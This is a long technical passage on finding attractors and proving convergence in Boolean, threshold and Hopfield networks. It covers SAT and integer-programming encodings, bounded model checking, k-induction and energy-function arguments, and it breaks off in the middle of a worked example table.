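To find cycles of period k, the encoding links k copies of the one-step constraints in a ring, so that the last copy leads back to the first. Every solution satisfies fᵏ(x) = x, but its true period may be smaller. A ring of six copies also allows fixed points and cycles of period 2 and 3, because 1, 2 and 3 divide 6. If x(0), x(1), …, x(5) are the states around the ring, the condition x(0) ≠ x(2) excludes cycles of period 2, x(0) ≠ x(3) excludes cycles of period 3, and either condition excludes fixed points. In general, it is enough to require x(0) ≠ x(k/p) for every prime p that divides k. To express each "≠"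 in clauses, the encoding adds one variable per neuron that is true when the two copies disagree on that neuron, and a clause that requires at least one disagreement.

For the eight-state network, a ring of two copies with x(0) ≠ x(1) has two solutions, which are the same cycle started from x(0) = 101 and from x(0) = 011. A cycle of period k turns up k times in this way, so once the solver has found it, blocking all of its states as values of x(0) saves work. Rings of three and four copies have no solutions here.

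A single integer program can also cover all periods up to some limit. Moon, Lee and Paulevé (2026), in *A Bilevel Integer Programming Approach for the Synchronous Attractor Control Problem*, use one to search for treatments in Boolean models of disease. A treatment fixes some genes at 0 or 1, and it works if every state of every remaining attractor has a desired trait. To test a treatment, the program searches for an attractor with a state that lacks the trait. The program has a chain of T_max steps and a binary variable w_t for each length t from 1 to T_max. Exactly one w_t equals 1, and for that t, big-M constraints force the chain to return to its first state after t steps. The attractor's true period may be a divisor of t, so a fixed point can appear as a loop of length 6. This doesn't affect the test, because a fixed point without the trait also rules the treatment out. Moon and colleagues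 solve the problem separately for each length, shortest first, since most attractors that rule out a treatment are short in practice.

Searches that stop at period T_max miss longer cycles, and in some networks they miss every attractor. One example is a ring of 16 threshold neurons in which neurons 2 to 16 each copy the neuron before them and neuron 1 takes the opposite of neuron 16 (a weight of −1 and a threshold of 0). After 16 steps every value has gone around the ring once and flipped once, so f¹⁶(x) is the opposite of x. After 32 steps the network is back at x. The period of every state therefore divides 32 but not 16, so it is 32. A solver would report "unsat" for fixed points and for every period from 2 to 31, although all 65,536 states lie on cycles.

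Setting the limit at twice the number of neurons would catch these cycles, but it can miss longer ones in other networks. Consider a network of 28 neurons arranged in five separate rings of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, where each neuron copies the one before it. If each ring starts with a single neuron on, the whole network returns to its starting state only after 2,310 steps.

### Proving that no cycle is missing

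Dubrova and Teslenko (2009), in *A SAT-Based Algorithm for Computing Attractors in Synchronous Boolean Networks*, found a way to list all attractors without guessing a maximum period. Their algorithm searches for long paths instead of closed rings:

1. Link k copies of the update step into a path from s(−k) to s(0). The initial k is the number of neurons, or 100 if there are more than 100.
2. Ask the SAT solver for any such path.
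3. If the last state, s(0), also occurs earlier on the path, the states between two successive occurrences form a loop. Mark this attractor by adding a blocking clause on s(0) for each of its states, and return to step 2.
4. If s(0) occurs only once, double k by adding earlier steps at the front of the path, and return to step 2.
5. When the solver finds no path, stop. The marked attractors are all there are.

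On the eight-state network, a run could look like this:

```
010 --> 101 --> 011 --> 101     101 recurs: mark 101 and 011
110 --> 111 --> 111 --> 111     111 recurs: mark 111
001 --> 000 --> 000 --> 000     000 recurs: mark 000
no path of 3 steps ends in an unmarked state: stop
```

A depth of 3 was enough here. If the search had begun at depth 1, the solver might have returned 110 → 111. The state 111 occurs only once on that path, so the algorithm would have doubled the depth to 2.

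Each part of the algorithm relies on the network being deterministic. A path can't leave a loop once it enters one, so a recurring state always belongs to an attractor. Blocking the marked states at the final state, s(0), therefore keeps them off the entire path, without blocking clauses for the other k states. Dubrova and Teslenko extend the path backwards so that the final state keeps the same variables at every depth and the old blocking clauses still apply.

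The stopping rule follows from the same property. If an attractor were still unmarked, a path could start on it, go round for k steps, for any k, and end in an unmarked state. The final "unsat" means that no path of k steps ends in an unmarked state, which proves that every attractor has been listed and that every possible starting state is on one of them after k steps.

In principle, the algorithm always finishes. Each solver call that finds a path either marks a new attractor, of which there are finitely many, or doubles the depth. Once the depth is at least the longest transient plus the longest period, the last state of every path has already appeared earlier in that path, so the algorithm stops doubling. But this sum can be enormous, and the formula grows with the depth.

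The encoding must also be deterministic. If it allows either output when a neuron's sum is exactly at its threshold, the algorithm could mark a false loop as an attractor.

Dubrova and Teslenko tested their program on seven models of gene networks, with 10 to 52 elements each. It solved each one in less than 0.1 seconds on a 750 MHz Pentium III with 256 MB of memory. They compared it with an earlier program based on binary decision diagrams, which represent a Boolean function as a graph with shared branches and can be compact or huge depending on the function. The earlier program solved six of the models, using about ten times as much memory, but ran out of memory on the largest, a model of fruit-fly development, while still building the diagram for a single update step.

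The seven models were fairly easy, though. Five had only fixed points, and the longest cycle in the other two had 7 states. Only the budding-yeast model needed its depth doubled, from 12 to 24. Dubrova and Teslenko expected the method to handle networks several orders of magnitude larger, but no real models of that size existed to test it on.

### What current tools can handle

Fixed-point searches now run on networks with thousands of elements, but they often fail. In *Scalable Counting of Minimal Trap Spaces and Fixed Points in Boolean Networks*, Kabir (2025) tested six tools on 645 networks with up to 5,000 elements, of which 245 were models of real systems and 400 were random. Each tool had 5,000 seconds and 8 GB of memory per network to count the fixed points.

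| Approach | Tool | Networks solved (of 645) |
|---|---|---|
| Listing every fixed point | k++ADF | 217 |
| Listing every fixed point | clingo | 227 |
| Decision diagrams | AEON | 247 |
| Exact counting without a list | GANAK | 317 |
| Approximate counting | ApproxASP | 413 |
| Approximate counting | ApproxMC | 420 |

Listing every fixed point thus worked for about a third of the networks. Counting worked better, which suggests that the obstacle is often the number of fixed points rather than the difficulty of finding one. Many gene models contain elements that stand for outside conditions and keep their value, and each of these can double the number of fixed points. Kabir chose settings for ApproxASP that put its estimate within a factor of 1.8 of the true number at least 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a memory with ten stable states from one with a million, but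 it doesn't identify any of the states.

Cycles have received less attention than fixed points. According to Moon and colleagues, most earlier work on the treatment problem considered only fixed points, and the existing model-checking method for attractors of every length often scaled poorly to larger networks. They report that their integer program scales much better and also solves the unrestricted problem if T_max, the limit on cycle length, is large enough. Setting a limit does not prove that longer cycles are absent.

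These results may not carry over to neural networks of the same size, because an element in a gene model usually depends on few others. Kochemazov and Semenov note that earlier SAT searches for cycles dealt with networks whose elements usually had one to three inputs. In a fully connected Hopfield network of 500 neurons, every neuron has 499 inputs, often with different weights, so the encoding is correspondingly larger.

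Kochemazov and Semenov solved problems on threshold networks with 500 or more elements, but their question was easier than finding every attractor. They asked where to place a few permanently active people so that most of an initially inactive crowd would become active within a certain number of steps. Once the solver chose a placement, the starting state and every later state were fixed, whereas a complete list of attractors for a 500-element network has to account for all 2⁵⁰⁰ starting states.

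### Searching only the feedback loops

The wiring of a network can make most of the search unnecessary. In a graph with an arrow from neuron i to neuron j whenever j depends on i, a feedback vertex set is a set of neurons whose removal leaves no loops. At a fixed point, the values of these neurons determine all the others, which can be computed one after another as in a feedforward network. So instead of checking all 2ⁿ states of an n-neuron network, a program can try the 2^|F| settings of a feedback vertex set F with |F| neurons. For each setting, it computes the rest of the state and checks whether the neurons in F would keep their values.

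In the eight-state network, neurons 1 and 2 form the only loop, so neuron 1 is a feedback vertex set. Setting x₁ = 0 gives x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 0. Neuron 1 then copies a 0, which matches its assumed value, so 000 is a fixed point. Setting x₁ = 1 gives the fixed point 111 in the same way. These two trials cover both values of x₁, so there are no other fixed points.

Aracena, Cabrera-Crot and Salinas (2020), in *Finding the fixed points of a Boolean network*, reduce the work further by using the signs of the connections, which in a threshold network are the signs of the weights. A loop is positive if it contains an even number of negative connections. By an earlier theorem, a network without positive loops has at most one fixed point. Aracena and colleagues prove that if such a network has a fixed point, every starting state reaches it within n steps. To find the fixed point or rule one out, it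 is therefore enough to run the network for n steps from any state and check whether one more step changes the state.

For example, the only loop in the ring of 16 neurons contains one negative connection, so it is negative. Starting from all zeros, the network reaches all ones after 16 steps, and the next step switches neuron 1 off. This single run proves that the ring has no fixed point.

For other networks, the method uses a set P of neurons that only has to break the positive loops, so it can be smaller than F. The program holds the neurons in P at each of their 2^|P| settings, runs the rest of the network for as many steps as it could need to settle, and checks whether the result is a fixed point of the original network. Each setting leads to at most one fixed point, so the network has at most 2^|P| of them.

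The number of loops to break matters more than the size of the network. A model of immune-cell activation with 321 elements needed only three in P, and Aracena and colleagues' program took less than half a second on it. On two smaller models, with 139 and 247 elements, it did not finish, because the sets it found had 39 and 42 elements. (Finding the smallest possible set is itself NP-complete, so the program uses a quick method that may return a larger one.)

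The shortcut saves almost nothing for Hopfield networks. Their weights are symmetric, so two connected neurons influence each other with the same sign and form a positive loop. If every neuron is connected to every other, P must contain all but one of them, and the number of settings falls only from 2ⁿ to 2ⁿ⁻¹.

The saving also shrinks for cycles. The neurons in F can change their values at every step of a cycle, so a program has to try sequences of settings instead of single settings. For period k there are up to 2^(k|F|) sequences, which can exceed 2ⁿ even when F is small.

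Another structural method looks for trap spaces, which Kabir's tools also count. A trap space is the set of all states in which some neurons have given fixed values and the rest are free, provided that no update leads out of the set. Every trap space contains at least one attractor, and checking that a set is a trap space requires only one update step, however long the attractor's period. Finding several trap spaces that don't overlap therefore proves that the network has at least that many attractors, but this doesn't rule out others. In the eight-state network, the smallest trap spaces are the two fixed points. The only trap space that contains the cycle between 101 and 011 is the set of all eight states, so a search for the smallest trap spaces misses the cycle.

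### Stable states that nobody stored

Training usually ensures, at best, that the desired patterns are stable, but it does not prevent other states from becoming stable too. In an associative memory, these extra stable states are called spurious memories, and a network started from a damaged pattern may settle into one of them instead of the original.

Some spurious states, which are stable patterns the network was not trained to store, are unavoidable in a Hopfield network with thresholds of zero. Reversing the sign of every neuron reverses the sign of every weighted sum, so if a pattern is stable and none of its sums is exactly zero, its mirror image is stable too. Other spurious states arise when stored patterns interfere with each other. McAlister, Robins and Szymanski (2025), in *Classifying States of the Hopfield Network with Improved Accuracy, Generalization, and Interpretability*,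 looked for spurious states in networks of 256 neurons by starting each network from 10,000 random states and recording where it settled. Each network had learned 2,000 patterns, far more than the roughly 35 that this type of training can reliably store, and the number of spurious states was similar to the number of patterns.

Random starts can find spurious states but can't show that none are left. If a stable state attracts one in every 10,000 starting states, 10,000 random starts have a 37% chance of missing it. They will almost certainly miss a stable state that attracts only itself. With a solver, the designer can add constraints that exclude the stored patterns before the first call. Any solution is then a spurious fixed point, and "unsat" proves that there are none.

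Some unplanned states can be useful, however. When many of the learned patterns are variations of a common pattern, the network may stabilise a typical example that was not in its training data, which McAlister and colleagues call a prototype. A solver lists prototypes along with the other unplanned states, and someone still has to decide which ones are useful.

Checking every state of a small network is feasible and shows how common unintended fixed points are. In *A Learning Algorithm for Threshold Boolean Networks with Prescribed Fixed Points*, Ruz (2026) trained threshold networks of 13 neurons to have ten particular fixed points, taken from a model of flower development, and then checked all 8,192 states. Networks trained with the perceptron rule, a classical method that adjusts the weights after each error, had about 17 unintended fixed points on average. Two versions of logistic regression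 produced 8 and 31.

Ruz's own method searches all 8,192 states for unintended fixed points in every training round and adds a penalty for each one it finds. None of the 30 networks had an unintended fixed point after training, but they kept only 8.5 of the ten intended ones on average, and just five networks had all ten. Training took about 20 seconds per network, compared with a few thousandths of a second for the perceptron rule.

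For networks too large to check state by state, Ruz suggests either sampling or a constraint-based search for unintended fixed points. A SAT solver with blocking clauses could perform the constraint-based search.

The penalty covers only fixed points, so the trained networks may still have unwanted cycles, which do occur in similar models. Ruz describes an earlier 12-element model of flower development that has six fixed points and seven cycles of period 2 with no biological meaning, so listing only its fixed points would miss more than half of its attractors.

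## Bounding stabilisation time by unrolling the network

When Dubrova and Teslenko's search for attractors ends, its last "unsat" result also shows that every starting state is on an attractor after k steps. Here k is the depth at which the search stopped, so the true stabilisation time may be much shorter. A tighter bound is useful when, for example, a memory must answer within ten steps. A solver can find the exact stabilisation time without listing any attractors.

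### The stabilisation query

Link T + 1 copies of the one-step constraints into a path, leave the starting state x free, and require the last two states to differ:

∃x: fᵀ(x) ≠ fᵀ⁺¹(x)

Any solution is a starting state from which the network is still changing after T steps. If there is no solution, every starting state reaches a fixed point within T steps.

A network with a cycle never passes this test, so the more general query compares states that are p steps apart:

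∃x: fᵀ(x) ≠ fᵀ⁺ᵖ(x)

Here "unsat" means that after T steps the network is always at a fixed point or on a cycle whose period divides p. With p = 6, for example, cycles of period 2, 3 and 6 pass the test and a cycle of period 4 fails it.

In the eight-state network, where f(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₂, x₁, x₁ OR x₂), the query with p = 1 has a counterexample for every T, because 101 and 011 alternate forever. With p = 2 and T = 0, the solver can return 001 as a counterexample, since the network is at 000 two steps later. With p = 2 and T = 1, the query has no counterexample, because f³(x) = f(x) for every state. This confirms the stabilisation time of 1.

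If we add a fourth neuron that copies the third, the state 0010 goes to 0001 and then to 0000, where it stays, so the query has a counterexample at T = 1. It has none at T = 2, because the first three neurons settle after one step and the fourth settles one step later.

If fᵀ(x) = fᵀ⁺ᵖ(x), applying f to both sides gives the same equation for T + 1. A bound that holds at T therefore holds at every larger T, so doubling and bisection can find the least T that works. If the stabilisation time is 11, the query fails at T = 1, 2, 4 and 8 and succeeds at 16. Bisection then tries 12, 10 and 11, which makes eight queries instead of the twelve needed to count up from 0. A counterexample from a failed query can shorten the search further, because running the network from it gives the length of its transient, and the search can skip every T below that length.

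The user also has to choose p. One way is to start with the periods that appear in simulations and enlarge p whenever a counterexample lies on a cycle with a new period. An energy argument shows that p = 2 is always enough for symmetric weights. With other weights, p can become very large. The network of five separate rings, with 28 neurons, needs p = 2,310.

*Lengths of attractors and transients in neuronal networks with random connectivities* (Just and Ahn, 2018) shows that a neuron and all the neurons that can influence it, directly or through others, form a group that evolves independently of the rest of the network. The whole network's transient is the longest transient of any group, and its period is the least common multiple of the groups' periods. The solver can therefore check each ring separately, with p = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11. If every neuron can influence every other, there is only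 one group, so splitting the network this way does not reduce the work.

### Long transient or cycle?

If there is a counterexample at some T, the network either settles later or ends up in a cycle whose period does not divide p. Running it longer will eventually show which, but this could take up to 2ⁿ steps.

A solver can search for a cycle by looking for a lasso, a path that returns to one of its own earlier states. The encoding links k copies of the update step and adds a clause requiring the last state to equal one of the earlier ones. To exclude fixed points, it also requires the last two states to differ. If all starting states are allowed, the loop can begin at the first state, so the rings of copies used to find cycles are enough. If the network may start only from certain states, for example damaged copies of a stored pattern, the lasso must also include the path from a starting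 state to the loop, because a cycle matters only if one of those states leads to it.

A lasso of this kind proves that the network doesn't settle at a fixed point. If the search finds none within k steps, a longer one may still exist. If the stabilisation query has a counterexample at the largest T that is practical to check and the lasso search finds nothing, it remains unknown whether the network stabilises.

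Using a solver to search for counterexamples of limited length is called bounded model checking. Biere, Cimatti and colleagues introduced it in *Symbolic Model Checking without BDDs* (1999), with an example that is in effect a network of three threshold neurons. A three-bit register shifts by one place at each step. It should fill with zeros, but a deliberate error makes it fill with ones. To refute the claim that the register eventually holds only zeros, the solver unrolls two steps and requires each of the three states to contain a 1, with a transition from the last state back to one of the three. It finds the state 111, which leads to itself. Without the transition back, the path would not refute the claim, because the register might still reach all zeros at the next step.

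### From a bounded check to an unbounded proof

A bounded search generally does not show what happens after its last step. Hardware engineers often accept this limitation because even small circuit modules can take days to verify completely, as Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) point out in *Neural Model Checking*.

The stabilisation query doesn't have this limitation, because once the states at steps T and T + p are equal, any two later states p steps apart are also equal. A proven bound also makes other checks complete. Suppose T = 11 and p = 2, and the claim is that neuron 5 never switches on from certain starting states. Every state the network visits is among x(0), …, x(12), so checking that neuron 5 is off in those 13 states proves the claim for all time. Biere and colleagues prove a general version for systems in which every path consists of a lead-in and a loop, both of limited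 length.

If no suitable p is known, the solver can use the recurrence diameter, which is the number of steps in the longest path that never repeats a state. In the eight-state network it is 2, because 010 → 101 → 011 has no repeats but every path of three steps has one. Once the solver proves that every path of k steps repeats a state, each transient and the period that follows it add up to at most k steps. This can be a poor bound on the stabilisation time alone. The five rings have no transients, but their recurrence diameter is 2,309.

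Researchers in other fields have found the recurrence diameter disappointing. *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024) describes it as a very imprecise bound that is also hard to compute. It is imprecise relative to the ordinary diameter, which counts steps along the shortest path between two states. Abdulaziz and Berger (2020), in *Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths*, give an example with four states in which every state is one step from every other. The diameter is 1, but a path can visit all four states in three steps. For larger systems the gap can be exponential, but it arises only when a state has several possible successors. A synchronous network without inputs has one path from each state, so the two diameters are equal.

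Computing the recurrence diameter is still difficult. Abdulaziz and Berger found the direct method impractical for most of the planning problems they tried. One obstacle is that all 5,050 pairs of states on a 100-step path must differ. For a synchronous network without inputs, it is enough to compare the last state with the 100 earlier ones, because if any two states on the path are equal, the last state also equals an earlier one. Systems designed to settle quickly can be much easier. *A Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) reports diameters of only 1 to 8 for synchronous fault-tolerant algorithms.

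The k-induction method can prove that something bad never happens without unrolling the whole transient. *Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) describes it as a combination of two checks. The base case shows that the first k states from any permitted start are good. The step case shows that k good states in a row, anywhere in the state space, are always followed by another good one.

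For example, if the eight-state network starts with neurons 1 and 2 off, neuron 1 never switches on. With k = 1 the step case of the proof fails, because neuron 1 is off in 010 and on in the next state, 101. The network never reaches 010 from the permitted starts, but the step case also covers unreachable states. With k = 2 the step case succeeds, because neurons 1 and 2 copy each other, so neuron 1 always has the value it had two steps earlier. The base case also holds, since neuron 1 is off in the first two states.

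The depth k can be far smaller than the recurrence diameter. Sheeran and colleagues use a ring of three bits, where each bit copies the one before it and only one bit is on at the start. One step is enough to prove that exactly one bit is always on. The same proof works for a ring of 1,000 neurons, whose recurrence diameter is 999.

In systems with inputs, k-induction can fail at every depth even though the claim is true. *Certified Sequential Sweep Without Unrolling* (2026) gives an example circuit with a loop of good states that the circuit can never reach from its start. One input keeps the circuit in this loop and another leads to a bad state, so there are arbitrarily long runs of good states that end in a bad one. Considering only paths that never repeat a state makes the method complete but requires a quadratic number of comparisons. A synchronous network without inputs can't leave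 a loop, so k-induction is complete for it without this extra condition.

### Clocks that synchronise themselves

*Analyzing Self-Stabilization of Synchronous Unison via Propositional Satisfiability* (Khoualdia, Cherif and colleagues, 2025) runs both kinds of query on a system that resembles a recurrent network with integer-valued neurons. Each process in a computer network has a clock that shows a value from 0 to m − 1. At every step, each process sets its clock to one more than the smallest value among its own clock and its neighbours' clocks, with m wrapping round to 0. The algorithm is self-stabilising if all clocks become equal from every starting state. The clocks then advance together, so the target is a cycle of period m instead of a fixed point.

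Let D be the largest distance between two processes. By an earlier theorem, the clocks always synchronise within 3D − 2 steps if m is at least 2 and at least 2D − 1. For smaller m, they may never synchronise. In a chain of three processes with m = 2, the clocks 0, 1, 1 become 1, 1, 0 and then 0, 1, 1 again. Earlier work had found such failures for every even m below 2D − 1 but left the odd values unresolved.

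Once the clocks are equal, they stay equal, so the convergence query only requires them to differ in the last state. A separate lasso query looks for unequal clocks that return to their starting values. Both covered the first 3D states. For chains and rings of 3 to 20 processes, with m from 2 to 20 and a limit of two hours per query, the solver CaDiCaL answered all 342 convergence queries on chains and 329 of the 342 on rings. Khoualdia and colleagues report that the clocks also synchronise for some values of m below the theorem's bound. For stars, in which every other process is connected only to a central one, the bound is exact because the clocks always synchronise if m is at least 3 but can fail to if m = 2.

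Many odd values of m remained undecided. For m = 5, every chain of 5 to 20 processes had a run that was still unsynchronised at the end of the unrolling, but no lasso within the allowed length. Unrolling to mⁿ states for n processes would settle the question, but with m = 5 and 20 processes that is about 10¹⁴ states.

Two additional constraints made the solver faster. The first requires the clocks to differ at every step. This already follows from their being different at the end, but stating it helped the solver finish three more convergence queries on rings. The same constraint can be added to the stabilisation query, because a counterexample at T is also one at every smaller T. The second uses the symmetry of rings to consider only starting states in which process 0 has the smallest clock value. This is sufficient because rotating a starting state around a ring rotates everything that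 follows. It cut the time for lasso queries on rings by 55%.

Stars were harder to check, with the average time for a convergence query rising from 27 seconds for six processes to 862 seconds for seven, because the encoding has a clause for every combination of clock values around the central process. Threshold neurons with many inputs need not cause the same growth in clauses, since a counter can encode their sums compactly.

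### Values that never quite settle

Real-valued networks may approach a fixed point without reaching it, so requiring two successive states to be equal is too strict. An alternative is to prove that the largest possible change in the state at step T is below some tolerance. *Exact Verification of First-Order Methods via Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (Ranjan, Park and colleagues, 2024) does this for optimisation algorithms that repeat a linear step followed by a ReLU or a similar piecewise linear function. Such an algorithm has the same form as a recurrent network with a constant input.

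The basic MILP could not get beyond 15 steps in two hours on a problem with 20 unknowns. With tighter bounds on the variables and added cuts, it reached 40 steps. It reached 70 on a network-flow problem with 63 connections.

These bounds are weaker than those for binary networks. On the flow problem, the largest possible change sometimes rose from one step to the next, so a bound at step T may not hold at T + 1. A small change also doesn't prove that a fixed point is near. If a ReLU neuron starts at 1 and multiplies its value by 0.999 at each step, it moves only 0.001 in the first step, although its fixed point is 0.

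### When neurons update one at a time

Under asynchronous update, the solver has to choose the update order as well as the starting state. At each step, the encoding adds one Boolean variable per neuron and requires exactly one of them to be true. The neuron whose variable is true takes its new value, and the others keep theirs. Two successive states can be equal just because the chosen neuron had nothing to change, so the query must instead test whether any neuron would still change if updated.

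Without further conditions, this query has useless counterexamples. In the eight-state network, updating only neuron 3 keeps the state at 101 forever. The usual remedy is to assume fairness, meaning that every neuron updates infinitely often. But the gaps between a neuron's updates can still be arbitrarily long, so no fixed number of updates is always enough for the network to stabilise. Counting rounds is better, where a round ends once every neuron has updated at least once.

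By this measure, the eight-state network settles in two rounds. The first time neuron 1 or 2 updates, it copies the other, and the two agree from then on. Neuron 3 then takes its final value when it next updates, which happens by the end of the second round. One round is not always enough, because from 101 the order 3, 1, 2 leads to 001, which is not a fixed point.

A solver can avoid modelling fairness by counting only the updates that change a neuron. No path in the eight-state network contains four such changes, so the network settles under every fair order. However, some networks settle only because of fairness. For example, a group of neurons may oscillate until another neuron is updated.

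The k-liveness method can handle such cases. As Ivrii, Nevo and Baumgartner explain in *k-FAIR = k-LIVENESS + FAIR*, the method combines the claim and the fairness conditions into one condition that must eventually hold forever, then proves a limit on how often this condition can fail. For an asynchronous network, a failure could be a round that ends in a state other than a fixed point. In the eight-state network, this can happen only once.

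A lasso is a valid counterexample under fairness if every neuron updates at least once in its loop. The three-neuron network that oscillates when updated in the order 3, 2, 1 has such a loop of six updates, two per neuron, so fairness doesn't guarantee that the network settles.

Biere and colleagues faced the same issue with an asynchronous circuit that shares a resource among several users. They checked whether every request eventually succeeds, using a model that needed a fairness condition for each gate, 18 per user. They had no upper bound on the length of a counterexample, so they could only show that none of length 5 or 10 existed. When they removed several of the fairness conditions, the solvers immediately found a counterexample, a lasso with only two unrolled steps.

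### How long transients usually are

Just and Ahn studied transients in large random networks. In their model, a neuron that fires must rest for a set number of steps. It can then fire again whenever enough of its inputs have just fired. Every possible connection exists with probability c/n, so a neuron has about c inputs on average.

If c is below 1 and a single input can make a neuron fire, transients typically grow like log n. If every neuron needs at least two inputs and c is small enough, they grow only like log log n. Transients lengthen as c approaches 1. For c = 1 − n^(−β), with β between 0 and ¼, the typical transient grows at least as fast as n^β and at most as fast as n^β ln n.

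In this last range, periods can grow faster than any power of n if every neuron rests for one step and needs only one input. The stabilisation query may then need a very large p even though T is modest, unless the network splits into smaller groups. Just and Ahn expect this growth to be too slow to show up in simulations of realistic size.

These results suggest trying small values of T first, but they describe typical random networks started from random states. The stabilisation query covers every starting state of one particular network, and some networks have transients whose length grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

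## Proving convergence with an energy function

Unrolling is impractical for networks with long transients, but an energy function makes it possible to prove that a network settles by checking only single steps. The function assigns a number to every state. If this number falls whenever the state changes, the network can never return to a state it has left, so a network with finitely many states must eventually stop changing. Hopfield used this argument in 1982 for networks with symmetric weights, which all share one energy formula.

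### One neuron at a time

Take n neurons with values −1 and +1, symmetric weights (wᵢⱼ = wⱼᵢ) and no connection from a neuron to itself. When neuron i updates, it becomes +1 if its weighted sum sᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₙxₙ is at least θᵢ, and −1 otherwise. The energy of a state is

```
E(x) = −(sum of wij·xi·xj over all pairs i < j) + (sum of θi·xi over all i)
```

Two neurons joined by a positive weight lower the energy if they are in the same state, and two joined by a negative weight lower it if they are in different states.

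Suppose neuron i flips and the others keep their values. The terms that contain xᵢ add up to −xᵢ(sᵢ − θᵢ), and nothing else in the energy changes. There are two cases:

- If the neuron goes from +1 to −1, then sᵢ < θᵢ, and the energy changes by 2(sᵢ − θᵢ), which is negative.
- If it goes from −1 to +1, then sᵢ ≥ θᵢ, and the energy changes by −2(sᵢ − θᵢ), which is negative or, in a tie, zero.

A flip at a tie leaves the energy unchanged but adds one to the number of neurons at +1. Because the energy never rises, the network could return to an earlier state only through flips at ties, which would raise that number. No state can therefore repeat, so the network changes state fewer than 2ⁿ times. After the last change, every neuron still gets its turn to update and none of them flips, so the state is stable.

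The proof fails without symmetry. The three-neuron network that oscillates when updated in the order 3, 2, 1 has a weight of 4 from neuron 3 to neuron 1 and −2 in the other direction. The proof can also fail when a neuron has a negative connection to itself. For example, a single neuron with a threshold of 0 and a weight of −1 to itself flips at every update.

In December 2025 Cipollina and colleagues published a version of this proof in Lean 4, a language in which a program checks every step of the reasoning. They believe it is the first formalisation of Hopfield networks. The theorem assumes a fair update order. For a fixed cyclic order, they also prove that a network of n neurons reaches a stable state within n·2ⁿ single-neuron updates. Each round of n updates either changes nothing, so the state is stable, or permanently rules out at least one of the 2ⁿ states.

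The stored patterns in a memory must also be stable, so Cipollina and colleagues formalise the Hebbian rule, which sets wᵢⱼ to the sum of pᵢpⱼ over all stored patterns p. Suppose there are m patterns, with m less than n, and any two of them agree on exactly half of the neurons. Then each neuron's weighted sum in a stored pattern is n − m times its own value. Since n − m is positive, the sum has the same sign as the neuron's value, so the pattern is stable. Real patterns rarely agree on exactly half of the neurons, and the Lean proof doesn't cover those that don't.

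A solver proves a fact about one network with given weights, while the Lean theorem holds for all Hopfield networks. To apply it, a user only has to check that the weights are symmetric and that no neuron is connected to itself.

### When all neurons update together

Synchronous update needs a different argument, as an example with two neurons shows. They are joined by a weight of 1 and have thresholds of 0, so each copies the other and the network alternates between (1, −1) and (−1, 1) forever. Flipping either neuron alone would lower the energy from 1 to −1, but flipping both leaves it at 1. If the neurons update in turn, the first copies the −1 and the network stays at (−1, −1).

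For synchronous update, the energy has to depend on two successive states. Let x be the previous state, y the present one and z the next. Define

```
E2(x, y) = −(sum of wij·yi·xj over all i and j) + (sum of θi·(xi + yi) over all i)
```

Because the weights are symmetric, most terms cancel when the network takes a step:

```
E2(y, z) − E2(x, y) = −(sum of (zi − xi)·(si − θi) over all i)
```

Here sᵢ is the weighted sum that neuron i receives from y, and zᵢ is +1 if sᵢ ≥ θᵢ and −1 otherwise. Every neuron with zᵢ ≠ xᵢ therefore lowers the energy by 2|sᵢ − θᵢ|. Each neuron has only finitely many possible sums, so lowering its threshold slightly, to a value strictly between two of them, removes ties (sᵢ = θᵢ) without changing its behaviour. The energy then falls at every step unless z = x, meaning that the network has returned to its state two steps before.

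On a cycle the energy must return to its starting value, so it can never fall. Every state on the cycle therefore recurs after two steps, and the period is at most 2, so the stabilisation query for these networks needs only p = 2. Eric Goles and Jorge Olivos published this bound on the period in 1981. The argument allows self-connections of either sign.

Goles and Martinez (1989) note in *Exponential Transient Classes of Symmetric Neural Networks for Synchronous and Sequential Updating* that cycles of period 2 cannot occur if the weight matrix is positive-definite. Such a matrix must have positive self-connections. If each of the two neurons above also has a self-connection of weight 2, its own value outweighs its neighbour's, and (1, −1) becomes a fixed point.

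*Dynamics of Discrete Time, Continuous State Hopfield Networks* (Koiran, 1994) uses an energy function to prove similar results for real-valued neurons. Under mild conditions, every trajectory converges to a fixed point if the neurons update in turn, and to a fixed point or a cycle of period 2 if they update together.

### From energy to a time limit

The bound of n·2ⁿ updates does not depend on how much the energy falls at each flip, but with whole-number weights there is a minimum fall. Consider 100 neurons with thresholds of 0, where every pair is joined by a weight of 1 or −1. There are 4,950 pairs, so the energy always lies between −4,950 and 4,950. A neuron's weighted sum has 99 terms, each 1 or −1, so it is odd and its absolute value is at least 1. Every flip therefore lowers the energy by at least 2, and the network settles after at most 4,950 flips, compared with the general bound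 of about 10³² updates.

More generally, let W be the sum of the absolute values of the weights, counting each pair once. With thresholds of 0 and no ties, a network makes at most W flips. If a neuron's sum is always even, ties can occur, but moving its threshold from 0 to −1 removes them without changing its behaviour. The limit is then W + n. Šíma, Orponen and Antti-Poika (1999), in *Some Afterthoughts on Hopfield Networks*, give this kind of bound and point out that it is polynomial in n if the weights are. (Earlier, Floréen (1991), in *Worst-case convergence times for Hopfield memories*, had halved the best worst-case bound then known.)

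Memories trained with the Hebbian rule have small weights, since storing m patterns gives no weight larger than m. For 256 neurons and 35 patterns, the limit is 1,142,400 flips. Synchronous update has a similar limit. Its two-step energy lies between −2W and 2W and, without ties, falls by at least 2 at each step until the network starts to repeat, so the network starts to repeat within 2W steps. For the network of 100 neurons, that is 9,900 steps.

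A solver must still unroll a network for many steps to reach these limits, though typical networks settle much sooner. Goles and Martinez report that simulated symmetric networks usually settle in a number of steps proportional to n.

### Symmetric networks that take exponentially long

Large weights allow large energies, and with them very long transients. Goles and Martinez construct such networks from neurons with values 0 and 1, starting with two neurons that visit all four of their states before stopping at (1, 1). Three more neurons make them do it twice. The weights of the five-neuron network are symmetric:

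```
            n1   n2   n3   n4   n5
neuron 1    −1    1    1   −2    1
neuron 2     1    1    1   −3    2
neuron 3     1    1    0    6    0
neuron 4    −2   −3    6    0    4
neuron 5     1    2    0    4    0
```

With thresholds of −½, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the network runs as follows under synchronous update:

```
step        0  1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9
neuron 1    0  1  0  1  1  1  0  1  0  1
neuron 2    0  0  1  1  1  1  0  0  1  1
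neuron 3    0  0  0  0  1  1  1  1  1  1
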